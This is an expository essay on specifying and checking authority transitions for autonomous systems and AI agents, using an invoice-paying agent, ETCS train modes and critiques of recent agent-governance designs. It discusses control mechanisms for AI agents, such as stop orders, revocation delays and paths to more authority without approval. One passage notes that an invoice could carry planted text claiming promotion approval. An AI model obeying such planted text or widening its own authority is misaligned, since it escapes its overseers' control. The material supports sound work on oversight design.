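# Who can change what an autonomous system is allowed to do: triggers, responsible parties and effects of authority transitions

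## Authority states and what each transition must specify

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Organisations rarely give such a system one fixed set of powers. They let it act freely at some times, have a person approve its actions at others, and switch it off when something goes wrong. Each of these arrangements is an *authority state*, a named condition that fixes what the system may do and under whose supervision. A *transition* is a move from one authority state to another. The rules for transitions specify what can trigger each one, who may order it, who is responsible for it, and what the system may do afterwards.

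Engineers in rail, shipping, aviation and road transport have long written rules of this kind. A train's control system, for instance, has a defined list of modes. Developers of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, started writing them much more recently.

The usual way to write down the rules is as a state machine, a model from computer science that lists the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. Exactly one state holds at any moment. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a person walking through locks it again, and pushing the locked arm leaves it locked.

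A state machine can be used for governance when its states are permissions. A turnstile's "unlocked" state is a simple example, since it means the next passenger may pass. If software has states such as "may only draft" and "may pay", whoever controls the transitions between them controls what the software may do.

In a hypothetical example, a company's software agent pays 100 supplier invoices a day in one ten-minute batch. In the Suspended state, the agent does nothing. In Advisory, it drafts payments and a person releases them. In Limited, it pays invoices by itself up to a ceiling. In Retired, it is permanently out of service.

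### Ability, permission and responsibility

The invoice agent runs the same code in Advisory as in Limited and can pay an invoice in both states. The only difference is whether anyone has allowed it to. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry body for digital identity), uses "functionality" for what a system can do and "authority" for its legitimate right to act. An employee who lacks permission usually knows it and holds back, but software is held back only where someone has built access checks. Bucci and Lu warn that without those checks, "systems act to the limits of what they can do".

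Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how this works at ExxonMobil, where reviewers rate each AI system on one five-level scale for capability and another for allowed autonomy. A system's allowed autonomy cannot exceed its capability, but the company may set it lower. It has set two systems one level lower. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and finish open-ended jobs, but a person supervises it and approves the consequential ones, because a faulty repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who must get through about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

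The power to give an order and the duty to answer for it can belong to different people. In the invoice example, any payments clerk may suspend the agent, but the finance director answers for the bills that then go out late. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) divides the powers behind an action more finely, into those that initiate, permit, constrain, reconfigure, perform or attest it. Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for, and they describe how failures change as autonomy rises, from bad advice to unwanted actions to faults in the design. Their account is useful for choosing a level of autonomy, but it doesn't establish which person is responsible.

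### Permission and activity

A program's runtime state, such as "running", "waiting" or "failed", describes what it is doing and is separate from its authority state, which defines what it may do. The invoice agent in Limited is idle for all but ten minutes a day, but its permission to pay stays the same throughout. If it crashes six minutes into a batch, its runtime state changes to "failed" while its authority state remains Limited. A technician who restarts it therefore also sets it paying again, without anyone having decided that it should. To prevent this, a company has to make a crash trigger an authority transition.

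Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, separates approval stages from execution states most strictly. Each fixed version of an agent's configuration passes through Draft, Validated, Approved, Released, Deprecated and Archived, and every step is an explicit governance decision. States such as Running and Waiting belong to a particular execution of that version, and nothing that happens during execution alters the version itself. A separate value records whether the version may go into use, and a fixed function computes it from the version's stage and three other assessments. A version never returns to an earlier stage, and any change to the configuration creates a new version. This suits the approval of software releases better than daily control, because a working system has to lose and regain permissions.

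This boundary is hard to maintain in practice. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft that no standards body has endorsed, gives every agent separate statuses for lifecycle, health, tasks, conversational turn-taking and governance, so an agent can be online, busy and quarantined at once. Yet an agent that an operator has suspended could appear as "paused" under lifecycle or "under-review" under governance. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, uses a single list of eight states for a mission. A mission moves from Executing to Verification when the software finishes its tasks, and from Degraded to Executing only after service has recovered and a human adjudicator has authorized the move. The list does not distinguish the first transition, which marks progress, from the second, which grants permission.

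### The definition

A state machine for governance consists of a set of authority states, a starting state from that set, and a set of allowed transitions. In symbols it is (S, s₀, T), where every member of T has seven parts:

(from, to, trigger, guard, authorizing party, responsible party, operational effect)

*From* and *to* are authority states. The *trigger* is the event that starts the transition: an order, a measured condition, a timeout or a loss of contact. The *guard* is a condition that must hold when the trigger occurs. The *authorizing party* is the person, body or component entitled to order or approve the transition. The *responsible party* is the named person or body accountable for the transition and for the system in the state that follows. The *operational effect* is what the system can and cannot do afterwards, including what happens to actions already under way. A *transition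 table* lists every allowed transition, one per row.

A *fallback state* is the restricted state that a system enters when no valid authority or no response is available. A *handover* is a transition that passes control from one human or machine operator to another, and a *revocation* withdraws a permission already granted. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator is wrong about which state the system is in or how it will leave that state. For example, a clerk who thinks the invoice agent is in Advisory when it is in Limited will assume that a colleague looks at every payment.

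The system refuses any transition that the table does not list. When a trigger arrives, the control software looks for a row with that trigger and the current state as its starting state. It then checks that the order comes from an authorizing party and that the guard holds. If it finds a row and both checks pass, it changes the state and applies the effect; otherwise, the state stays the same.

### The invoice agent's table

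The agent starts in Suspended, so its first activation goes through the same row as any later return.

| From | To | Trigger | Guard | Authorizing party | Responsible party | Operational effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | Advisory | Order to resume | No earlier suspension remains unexplained | Finance director and an auditor, jointly | Finance director | Agent may draft payments; a person must release each one. Payments held since the suspension become drafts. |
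| Advisory | Limited | Order to promote | A written review of the drafts made since the agent last entered Advisory is on file | Finance director | Finance director | From the next daily batch, agent pays invoices up to the ceiling and drafts the rest. |
| Limited | Advisory | Daily check finds three or more errors in the day's 100 payments | None | Checking software, under the finance director's standing rule | Finance director | Agent may only draft. Unsent payments become drafts; sent payments stand. |
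| Advisory | Suspended | Order to stop | None | Any payments clerk | Finance director | Agent stops drafting. Clerks process invoices by hand. |
| Limited | Suspended | Order to stop | None | Any payments clerk | Finance director | Agent sends nothing more, even in mid-batch. Unsent payments wait; sent payments stand. |
| Suspended | Retired | Order to retire | No payments are waiting | Finance director | Finance director | Agent loses its bank access permanently. Records remain. |

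The table lists six of the twelve possible moves between the four states. The agent cannot go straight from Suspended to Limited, so after any suspension it must pass through Advisory and a new review. It cannot leave Retired. A move must match its whole row in the table, not just the pair of states, so a clerk's order to move the agent from Advisory to Limited is refused even though that move is listed.

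The rule also prohibits any transition that was left out of the table by mistake. For example, the finance director cannot move the agent from Limited to Advisory on a hunch that something is wrong. Either the daily check must find three errors, or a clerk must suspend the agent, in which case the auditor has to come in before it can draft again. The company may want that, but more likely somebody forgot to include a row for the director.

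Omissions do most harm in transitions that take permissions away. Bucci and Lu recommend that a system deny by default whenever it cannot confirm that it has authority for an action, including during network outages. This is sound for actions and for transitions that add permissions, but denying a stop order leaves the system with the permissions the order was meant to remove. If the server that checks clerks' identities went down during the batch, the agent would ignore the clerk's stop order and keep paying. The two stop rows therefore have no guard and allow any clerk to stop the agent. A cautious designer would also make the loss of that server a trigger for suspension.

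Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), three Ericsson engineers, deliberately accept some of this danger in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*. They propose a state machine for the software tools that AI agents use to run telephone networks, and it forbids any direct move from Trusted to Restricted or Revoked. A failing tool must first spend time in Monitored (24 hours by default) and then at least four hours in Restricted. The delay keeps a good tool from losing its permissions over a brief disturbance during maintenance. But it also lets a tool that suddenly goes badly wrong keep its power to change the network for a day, unless the operator rewrites the trust policy, which lets the tool pass through several states at once. The paper's safety theorem concerns only whether every step is on the list of allowed transitions, so it does not address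 whether the list is wise.

Each column of the invoice table is necessary. Without *from*, an order to promote would work on a suspended agent and bypass the auditor. Without *to*, a clerk's stop order might leave the agent drafting, or retire it. Without the trigger, three errors would sit in a report until someone decided to act on them. Without the guard, the finance director could promote the agent on its first morning, before anyone had read a draft. Without an authorizing party, anyone with a login could order the promotion, and so could the agent. Without a responsible party, an automatic demotion would leave 100 drafts waiting the next day and no one responsible for getting them released. Without the operational effect, if a clerk stopped the agent four minutes into the batch, with about 40 payments sent, nothing would specify what happens to the other 60.

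The responsible party is the same in all six rows, but the column is still useful because the clerk can see from it that someone else will answer for the late invoices. A clerk who feared the blame might hesitate to stop the agent.

### Why state, event and next state are not enough

Computer scientists commonly define a state machine as (S, s₀, Σ, δ, F), where S is the set of states, s₀ the starting state, Σ the set of possible events, δ a function that gives the next state for each state and event, and F the set of final states. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) uses this form for a proposed citizen voting system, with a table of current state, event and next state.

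Such a state machine predicts where a system will go but leaves out too much for governance. Suppose the invoice agent's log reads "Suspended, resume, Advisory". The entry would be the same whether the finance director and an auditor signed off after a week of inquiry or a technician typed the command to clear a warning. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) note that, for security software that moves between Monitor, Alert and Enforce on an AI system's recommendation, the final state alone doesn't explain who acted or on what evidence. Their log has seven fields for every transition: the time, the actor, the policy, the state before, the state after, a pointer to the evidence, and the outcome. If a check fails, the software refuses the change before enforcing anything. Refusals need a record too, but in one of their 36 test scenarios a refusal left no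 log entry. The log also lacks a field for the person who answers for the change, who may be someone other than the actor.

An ordinary state machine can include the authorizing party in the definition of an event, such as "resume, ordered by the finance director with an auditor". Sharma and colleagues do something similar. Their transitions have five parts (from, to, trigger, guard, action), and the human operator appears inside some of the triggers and guards. This makes the approval requirements easy to misread. The caption to their diagram requires operator approval for all three transitions by which a tool regains trust, but their table requires it for only two and lets a tool return from Monitored to Trusted without it, given a clean record and a high enough score. If the table had a separate column for the authorizing party, they would have had to decide whether that transition needs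 approval.

The objection fails altogether for the responsible party. Who is responsible for a transition does not affect whether it happens, so a formalism designed to compute the next state does not need that information.

The design in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) is the closest to the invoice agent. Weber and Taneja criticize existing scales of autonomy for describing the levels without specifying how an agent moves between them. In their design, an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time and can never promote itself. After an initial period of observation, promotion requires that people correct the agent's work less often than three review periods earlier, that the correction rate is below a fixed limit, that an automatic quality score (where one exists) is high enough, and that a human has authorized the step. Demotion is automatic when quality drops. They want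 a record of who authorized what, but their formula represents human approval only as 0 or 1 and doesn't specify whose approval is required. They also point out that a low correction rate can mean a reviewer has stopped reading carefully, which is also a weakness of the invoice agent's written review.

### No common standard

No common standard defines the authority states or what each transition must specify. The closest document is ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), whose scope includes state transition and the process and cost of transferring control. Recent papers each define their own states. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) moves an agent from Draft through Approved, Published and Deprecated to Retired. Its table gives the starting state, ending state, required evidence and trigger for each transition, and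 lists human sign-off as one item of evidence. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers the automated repair of large networks, uses the states Advisory, Supervised, Monitored, Autonomous and Self-improving.

Papers use the same state names with different meanings. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, a "draft" agent is awaiting approval, while for Weber and Taneja "draft" is a level of autonomy that an agent has to earn. The Ericsson design demotes a tool to "monitored" after suspicious behaviour, whereas in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* "monitored" is a promotion that lets the agent act without asking first, with people reviewing its work later. An operator who connected two such systems by matching state names could give a tool under suspicion the freedom of a trusted one, so states are better compared by their operational effect.

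## A working transition table and how to check one

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common signalling standard for Europe's railways. Equipment on board the train shows the driver the permitted speed and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. The equipment's mode determines how much it enforces, so each mode is an authority state. Drivers and signallers move trains between these modes every day under written rules.

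A train's ETCS equipment starts up in Stand-By mode, according to *Stand-By (SB)*, a chapter of the European Railway Agency's handbook for ETCS drivers. The driver enters an ID, a train number and other data, but is not yet responsible for the train's movements. If the train rolls further than a distance set by each country, the equipment brakes it. Stand-By corresponds to the invoice agent's Suspended state.

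### Staff Responsible, step by step

A train normally runs in Full Supervision mode, where its equipment has a complete description of how far and how fast the train may go. When the trackside equipment cannot supply that description, for example because it does not know where the train is, the driver can move the train on their own responsibility in Staff Responsible mode.

The European Railway Agency's handbook chapter on this mode, *Staff responsible (SR)*, gives the procedure for lines without trackside signals. The signaller sends the driver European Instruction 7, a standard written instruction that permits the start. A symbol with a flashing frame appears on the driver's screen, and the driver acknowledges it by holding a button for two seconds, so that a stray touch does not change the mode. The driver then runs on sight, slowly enough to stop within the stretch of track he can see.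 He must check himself that the track is free and that the points, the movable rails that set the route, are set correctly. At the next ETCS stop marker, he stops and reports to the signaller.

The equipment supervises the train throughout. It enforces a ceiling speed and a maximum distance, both taken from settings called National Values, and prevents the train from running backwards.

This example has all seven parts of a transition. The train goes from Stand-By to Staff Responsible when the driver presses the button (the trigger), provided the press lasts two seconds (the guard). The signaller authorizes the move, and the driver is responsible for the train afterwards. The operational effect is permission to run on sight within speed and distance limits. The equipment times the press, but the driver and the signaller have to make sure that an instruction exists, so that part of the transition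 depends on people following the rule book.

On lines with trackside signals, the driver must have an authorization for the train movement and check the speed limit before pressing the button, but does not need Instruction 7. The same change of mode needs a separate row for each kind of line because the authorizing step differs.

The signaller's distance limit and the equipment's may differ. The signaller's instruction runs to the next stop marker, or past several markers if national rules allow it, while the equipment's distance is a National Value. The driver can also change the equipment's limits. When the train is at a standstill in Staff Responsible, he may enter a new speed and distance, and his speed then takes precedence over the national one. If a value fails the equipment's range check, he can overrule the check by holding the "Yes" button for two seconds. He can also reset the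 distance by using Override, a function for passing the point where the train's authority ends. These limits protect well against inattention, but much less against a driver who has decided to go further.

### The ways out of the mode

The European Railway Agency lists thirteen modes that a train can enter from Staff Responsible. These are the main ones.

| To | Initiated by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
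| Full Supervision | Order from the trackside | Equipment supervises speed and distance in full |
| On Sight | Order from the trackside | Driver still watches for obstacles; equipment supervises more closely |
| Shunting | Driver, or order from the trackside | Train may make shunting movements |
| Stand-By | Driver closes the desk | Driver loses responsibility for movements; equipment guards against rolling |
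| Trip | Train passes its maximum distance | Driver sees "SR distance exceeded"; equipment brakes the train |
| Trip | Order from the trackside | Equipment brakes the train |
| System Failure | Fault in the equipment | Equipment brakes the train |
| Isolation | Driver isolates the equipment | Equipment no longer supervises the train |

Isolation gives the driver the most freedom and the least supervision, and he initiates it himself. It is necessary because a train with broken equipment would otherwise block the line, but a designer of software agents should hesitate before copying it.

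The handbook does not rank the exits by priority, although two rows would apply if a train overran its distance just as the trackside equipment commanded Full Supervision. The engineers who build the equipment need a ranking, whereas a driver can simply respond to whatever mode appears on the screen. The engineers' governing document is the system requirements specification, SUBSET-026.

### Tables that software can check

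Engineers have had a method for writing such tables since the late 1970s, when David Parnas and colleagues worked with the US Naval Research Laboratory on requirements for the A-7 attack aircraft's flight software. They wrote much of the document as tables, and their method became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). Each row of an SCR mode transition table gives the current mode, an event and the new mode. Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues at the laboratory later gave the tables an exact mathematical meaning and built software that checks them for missing cases and conflicting rows.

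In SCR an event is the instant at which a condition changes from false to true. The notation @T(c) stands for "c becomes true", and a WHEN clause adds a guard. This precision matters even for a rule as simple as the distance limit in Staff Responsible. A train trips when it passes the limit and Override is not active, which an engineer could write in two ways:

@T(beyond limit) WHEN (Override inactive)

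@T(beyond limit AND Override inactive)

Suppose the train passes the limit while Override is active, and Override then ends. Under the upper formula nothing happens, because the guard was false at the instant the train crossed the limit. Under the lower formula the train trips as soon as Override ends. An English sentence can leave it unclear which rule is meant, but a writer using the notation has to choose one.

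Checking single rows is not enough, because some faults appear only after a sequence of events. To find these faults, engineers use *model checking*, in which a program begins at the starting state, applies every possible trigger, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The program tests a given rule in every state it reaches. If the rule fails in a state, the program prints the steps that led to it, which engineers call a counterexample. Engineers also use model checking to look for mode confusion.

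*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that plans, calls tools and learns. The model has 273 reachable states, and five rules hold in all of them. For example, the agent cannot call a tool without a token that permits the call, and it can never create write permission for itself. The checker also comes with five deliberately broken models and finds the shortest possible counterexample for each. These are useful because a checker that finds no faults may not have been testing anything.

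The invoice agent has only four states, so the checks can be done by hand.

### An outcome for every trigger

A table is *complete* if every trigger has an outcome in every state. The invoice agent has five triggers and four states, so a complete table needs twenty entries. Each entry below is the state the agent goes to, and a dash means nothing changes.

| Current state | Resume | Promote | Three errors | Stop | Retire |
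|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | Advisory | – | – | – | Retired |
| Advisory | – | Limited | – | Suspended | – |
| Limited | – | – | Advisory | Suspended | – |
| Retired | – | – | – | – | – |

Six of the twenty combinations change the state, and the other fourteen are marked with dashes. The table passes the check only because a rule says that an unlisted transition leaves the state unchanged. Somebody still has to read the fourteen dashes and decide whether each is intended. A stop order in Suspended can safely do nothing. The dash for three errors in Suspended is more doubtful, because it means the software discards a report of bad payments.

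*HEXIS* (2026), a method for turning an agent's written instructions into a state machine, builds in completeness. Every non-final state has an ordered list of exits, and the condition on the last exit is always true, so a run can't get stuck because no rule matches. Every loop also has a limit, so a run can't loop forever. But a case the designer forgot also goes through the last exit, whether or not it belongs there.

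A transition table also needs an outcome for when no valid response arrives. In SE Goldmine's *Entering and leaving LS*, a set of requirements for the Limited Supervision mode of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the equipment requests an acknowledgement from the driver before it switches and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. *Faramesh* (2026) puts a checkpoint between an agent and its actions, and treats any failure to produce a valid decision record as a denial. A rule like this has to exempt stop orders, because otherwise a missing record could block one.

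A guard can also be impossible to evaluate. If the file server is down, the finance director's order to promote the invoice agent fails because nobody can tell whether the written review exists. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) separates this case from a proven violation. HOLD means facts are missing, and the same request may continue once they arrive. REJECT means reliable facts confirm a violation, and unrelated evidence cannot turn the rejection into a pass. Both stop the promotion, but a director told only "refused" might write a second review when he only needed to wait for the server.

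People checking a table by eye miss cases. Sharma and colleagues, the Ericsson engineers, give each network tool a trust score from 0 to 100, and they offer a written proof that every tool's state will match its score after any policy change. With the default settings, their formula assigns a score of 75 to Monitored, because Trusted begins at 80. But the procedure that re-examines the tools demotes a Trusted tool only when its score is below 70. A Trusted tool with a score of 75 therefore stays Trusted, which contradicts the claim, although they state that the proof covers every possible case. A model checker would have tested a score of 75, but they leave model checking to future work.

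A completeness check also covers only the triggers that somebody has listed. The invoice grid has no column for "the finance director is ill" or "the identity server is down", and checking all twenty combinations will not reveal that these triggers are missing.

### Two triggers at once

A table is *deterministic* if the same state and the same events always give the same result. It may not be deterministic if two rows can apply at once and no rule says which takes priority. Suspended, Advisory and Limited each have two exits, so this could happen in any of them. It is most likely in Limited, because the error check and a worried clerk may both respond to the same bad payments.

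Suppose the daily check runs while the batch is still going out. After 40 payments, it finds three errors just as a clerk orders a stop. What happens to the other 60 payments depends on which trigger the software handles first.

If it handles the stop first, the agent goes to Suspended and the 60 payments wait. The error report then arrives in Suspended, matches no row, and is lost. If it handles the error report first, the agent goes to Advisory and the 60 payments become drafts. The stop then moves the agent to Suspended, but the drafts remain, and a colleague who doesn't know about the stop can still release them. The agent ends in the same state both times, but the consequences for the money differ. Worse, software that handles one trigger per cycle and discards the rest could lose the clerk's stop order and leave the agent in Advisory.

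To fix this, the stop order must rank above every other trigger and apply to all unsent payments. The software must also keep the error report. Otherwise the finance director and the auditor could find an innocent explanation for the suspension and resume the agent without knowing about the three errors. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* similarly requires the system to preserve negative facts for later evaluation.

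An alternative to ranking is to use guards that can never both hold. In the Ericsson design, a Monitored tool can fall to Restricted only with a score below 50 and return to Trusted only with a score of at least 80. This works for measurements but not for a clerk's order, which may come at any time.

### A way into the fallback state, and out of it

The fallback state has to be *reachable*, meaning that some sequence of allowed transitions leads to it from every state in which the system can act. The invoice agent meets this requirement because one unguarded stop order takes it from either Advisory or Limited to Suspended. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), an architecture for running many agents together, also meets it. Its table of permitted next states has ten states in which a job is still open, and each leads to Terminated in one step.

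Reachable does not mean that the system will get there. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a protocol for agents that conduct consultations, states a stronger requirement in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences:

□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED))

The square stands for "always" and the diamond for "eventually", so every prescription must at some point lead to a review or an abort. The paper treats this as a safety property that its runtime checks enforce by refusing illegal transitions. But these checks don't guarantee a review or an abort, because an agent can prescribe and then sit idle without making an illegal transition. Anyone can check the rule on the log of a finished consultation, but enforcing it during a live one requires a deadline for the review or abort.

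The exits from the fallback state need checking too. The invoice agent's second fault is that both exits from Suspended require the finance director. If a clerk stops the agent on the day the director goes into hospital for two weeks, nobody can resume or retire it. The clerks then process about 1,000 invoices by hand over ten working days. The director is also the responsible party in every row, so nobody is accountable for the late invoices until he returns.

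Naming a deputy and specifying what counts as absence is a better repair than automatically returning the agent to Advisory after three days without an answer. The automatic return would unblock the agent, but the agent would regain permission because someone was away. The deputy cannot be the auditor, because one person could then issue the resume order alone.

*AgentCity* has the same gap in its table for individual tasks. A task waiting for automatic verification fails after five minutes by default, so that a missing response cannot hold up the mission. The table has no time limit for a task waiting for a human adjudicator.

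A reachability check can also reveal a more ordinary missing exit. In the Ericsson table, a tool can reach Deregistered, the state for permanent removal, only through Revoked, and an established tool reaches Revoked only if its score falls below 20. The design lists "version superseded" as a reason for removing a tool, but a superseded tool that has behaved well for years cannot reach Deregistered unless the operator raises the thresholds enough for its good score to count as bad.

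### Paths to more authority

The last check is for any path that gives a system more authority without an authorizing party. An engineer deletes every transition that a person or body must approve. If the remaining transitions can still take the system to a state with more authority, the table fails.

For the invoice agent, this deletes the orders to resume, promote and retire. The remaining transitions only reduce its authority, to Advisory or Suspended, so the agent passes the check.

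In the Ericsson table, a new tool moves from Learning to Trusted after at least seven days with fewer than two anomalies. No person has to approve the move because the operator's standing policy authorizes it. A setting called automatic recovery also lets a policy change take a tool from Restricted to Trusted in one pass if its score is high enough, although the table requires an operator's approval for the first step. An operator may be content to approve in advance like this, but a single policy edit can then restore many tools at once.

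*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has a shortcut that is easier to overlook. A job normally passes through Authorized, Discovering and Planned before it reaches Executing. It can also go from Normalized, an early stage, to Escalated, where it waits for a decision by a person or an independent authority, and then straight to Executing. Somebody accountable approves the move, and that approval has to cover the authorization and the plan that the job skipped, but the list of permitted states doesn't require the approver to look at them.

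Authority can grow without a transition. If an administrator raises the invoice agent's payment ceiling from €1,000 to €1 million, the state is still Limited and every check still passes. ETCS has the same weakness where the driver enters his own speed and distance limits, though he can do so only at a standstill and the system brakes the train if it moves while he is typing. A company could treat a change to the ceiling as a separate transition, with its own row and authorizing party.

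### Gradual revocation and the right to abort

The Ericsson design and *AgentCity* have opposite rules on how quickly anyone may withdraw a permission. Under the Ericsson design's default waiting times, a tool takes at least 28 hours to go from Trusted to Revoked, however far its score has fallen.

That delay is risky in an emergency. The paper's running example is a fictional tool that tunes radio antennas and makes 847 configuration changes in 72 hours, or about 280 a day. If it went badly wrong while Trusted, it could make about 280 more changes during its compulsory day in Monitored. The main protection during that day is a notification sent to the systems that use the tool. In the example, another vendor's agent receives the notification and immediately stops using the tool's recommendations, but that is the other vendor's choice. Oddly, a tool still in Learning goes straight to Revoked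 after a critical violation, so the design can cut off a new tool faster than an established one with the same fault.

Sharma and colleagues defend the slow path with a simulation in which no tool with a score above the restriction threshold lost all trust. The guard on revocation requires a score below 20 for tools past their learning period, so this could not have happened to them anyway. In a more informative experiment, 1.8% of tools still reached Revoked when they should not have, even with a correction that stops one cause from counting twice. Mistaken revocations are therefore a real problem, and a delay gives operators time to catch them.

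The argument is much weaker for Restricted, which only takes away a tool's power to make changes. The paper describes a mistaken restriction as doing little harm and correcting itself. If so, there is little reason to wait 24 hours before imposing one. Adding a row that moves a tool directly from Trusted to Restricted after a critical violation would keep the long wait before Revoked, where it does the most good.

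*AgentCity* lets its Override Panel, a group of human adjudicators, abort a mission from any state with no waiting time. But the panel may be slow to assemble. Its minimum quorum is five, and the paper recommends seven, so that a couple of corrupt or mistaken members cannot decide the outcome. At night, the damage may be done before five adjudicators can be found. The abort order is also a blockchain transaction, so an outage of the machine that sequences transactions could delay it.

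Read literally, "any state" includes Completed, so the panel could abort work that is already finished. An abort is also final, because the table has no transition out of Aborted. A false alarm therefore ends the whole mission, and a panel that knows this may hesitate. *AgentCity* reduces this problem by acting faster and more narrowly. When monitoring software detects abnormal behaviour, it freezes the affected task without asking anyone, and a human adjudicator later decides whether the task may continue. Letting software impose small, reversible restrictions at once, while requiring people to agree on large, irreversible ones, suits emergencies better than the Ericsson sequence does.

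### From the specification to the installed system

All these checks apply to a description of a system, and that description may lack detail. The safety proof by Sharma and colleagues leaves out the guards, so it would still hold if a tool moved from Monitored to Trusted on the wrong score.

The program that carries out the table can also differ from it, as *AgentCity*'s own table and pseudocode do. The table gives the Override Panel the power to abort a mission, but the pseudocode accepts the order from a single adjudicator, or from anyone once the mission has failed. A stranger could therefore end a failed mission before the repair process could revive it. The table also has a Degraded state for long outages, which the pseudocode's list of states omits. The function that completes a task requires the mission to be in Executing, but none of the functions published for the mission contract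 puts it there. A model checker could approve the table without detecting these problems.

Railways deal with the gap by testing equipment against the specification. ERA's *Scope of the Test Specifications* (2026) lists the test cases to apply and the test sequences to run. Unlike a proof, these tests examine the real equipment, but they cover only the sequences that somebody thought to write down. Proofs about ETCS also require an engineer to translate the rules in SUBSET-026, which are expressed in a variety of ways, into one formal model. openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* selects passages that represent this variety for trying out modelling software. If the engineer misreads a paragraph, the checker will not detect the mistake.

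Installed equipment may not follow the current rules. The European Union's signalling regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, does not apply to equipment already in service by 28 September 2023, with exceptions such as renewal, upgrading and certain extensions of a vehicle's area of use. An engineer who wants to rely on a proof about the latest specification first has to find out which version the train is running.

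## What can trigger a transition

Control software can't directly observe the triggers listed in a transition table. It infers them from evidence, such as a message, a sensor reading or a silence, and that evidence can mislead. A trigger can therefore fire when the event did not happen, or fail to fire when it did. For the invoice agent, a false demotion gives the clerks extra work, while a missed demotion or a false promotion lets bad payments go out.

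A trigger can be a person's order, a measured condition, a timeout or a loss of contact. The condition may also be the system's own assessment, such as a report of low confidence, which raises further problems.

### Orders from people

The evidence for an order is a message, such as a typed command or a button press. The software has to check who sent it, whether that person may give the order, and whether the order is current and meant for this agent. If the finance director signed a promotion order in March and somebody resends it in June, the order is no longer valid even though the signature still is. AI agents also read text written by strangers, and an invoice could contain the sentence "the finance director has approved promotion". The control software should therefore accept orders only through a channel separate from the documents that the agent processes.

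The invoice agent's stop orders have no guard, so a clerk who clicks on the wrong agent will halt a healthy one. But people notice that mistake the same day, because payments stop. A mistaken promotion can go unnoticed for weeks, so promotion orders need a strict guard.

An order can also fail to take effect without the sender knowing. If the invoice agent's software ignored unknown commands, for example, a clerk who mistyped "stop" might go home believing that the agent was off. *State machine* documents a control program for a battery-powered device. The program raises a hard error for any unknown trigger instead of ignoring it. It also records every transition that its guards block, such as starting a mission when the device is too hot. The guards work only when a request includes temperature or battery readings. One part of the program adds these automatically, but a request that arrived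 by another route without them would presumably go unchecked.

Even a genuine order from the right person can do harm if the guard is wrong about the machine's state. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint on moving authority between people and AI systems, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware that physically blocked dangerous settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software alone. When operators typed a particular sequence quickly, the software failed to detect that the machine was in the wrong mode, and the machine delivered a dose hundreds of times too high. A guard is safer if it measures the machine's state directly, independently of the software that carries out the order.

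### Measured conditions

The invoice agent is demoted when the daily check finds three or more errors in 100 payments. Each day's count is exact, but it gives only a rough estimate of the agent's underlying error rate, which is what the company wants to know.

Suppose each payment has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* errors in 100 payments is then given by the binomial formula:

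P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* payments are wrong. The rule does not fire on zero, one or two errors, so the probability that it fires is 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2).

Say the company regards an error rate of 1% as normal. Then:

P(0) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

P(1) = 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.370

P(2) = 4,950 × 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁸ = 0.185

These add up to 0.921, so the rule fires on about 8% of days although nothing is wrong with the agent. If the true rate rises to 4%, the three terms are 0.017, 0.070 and 0.145, so the rule fires on about 77% of days and misses the problem on the other 23%.

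Moving the threshold trades one kind of failure for the other.

| Errors needed to demote | Fires at a true rate of 1% (wrongly) | Fires at a true rate of 4% (rightly) | Misses at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 91% | 9% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 77% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 57% | 43% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 37% | 63% |

No row is good at both, because 100 payments are too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 4% rate reliably. A larger sample would help. If the company counted errors over a five-day week of 500 payments and demoted the agent on 11 or more, it would wrongly demote an agent with a 1% error rate in 1.3% of weeks and catch one with a 4% rate in 99% of weeks. The daily rule gives at least one false demotion in 34% of weeks.

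But the weekly rule is slow. At a 4% error rate, the agent makes about 20 bad payments before the week's count is complete, compared with about five before the daily rule triggers. The weekly rule would also let an agent that got every payment wrong continue until Friday. A sensible company would run both, with a daily threshold of five or more bad payments to catch sudden failures and the weekly count to catch gradual decline.

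The share of justified demotions also depends on how often the agent's error rate actually rises. If the rate is 4% on one day in fifty and 1% on the rest, only about one demotion in six under the daily rule of three happens on a day with the higher rate. The finance director would come to expect false alarms and might sign the next written review without reading it.

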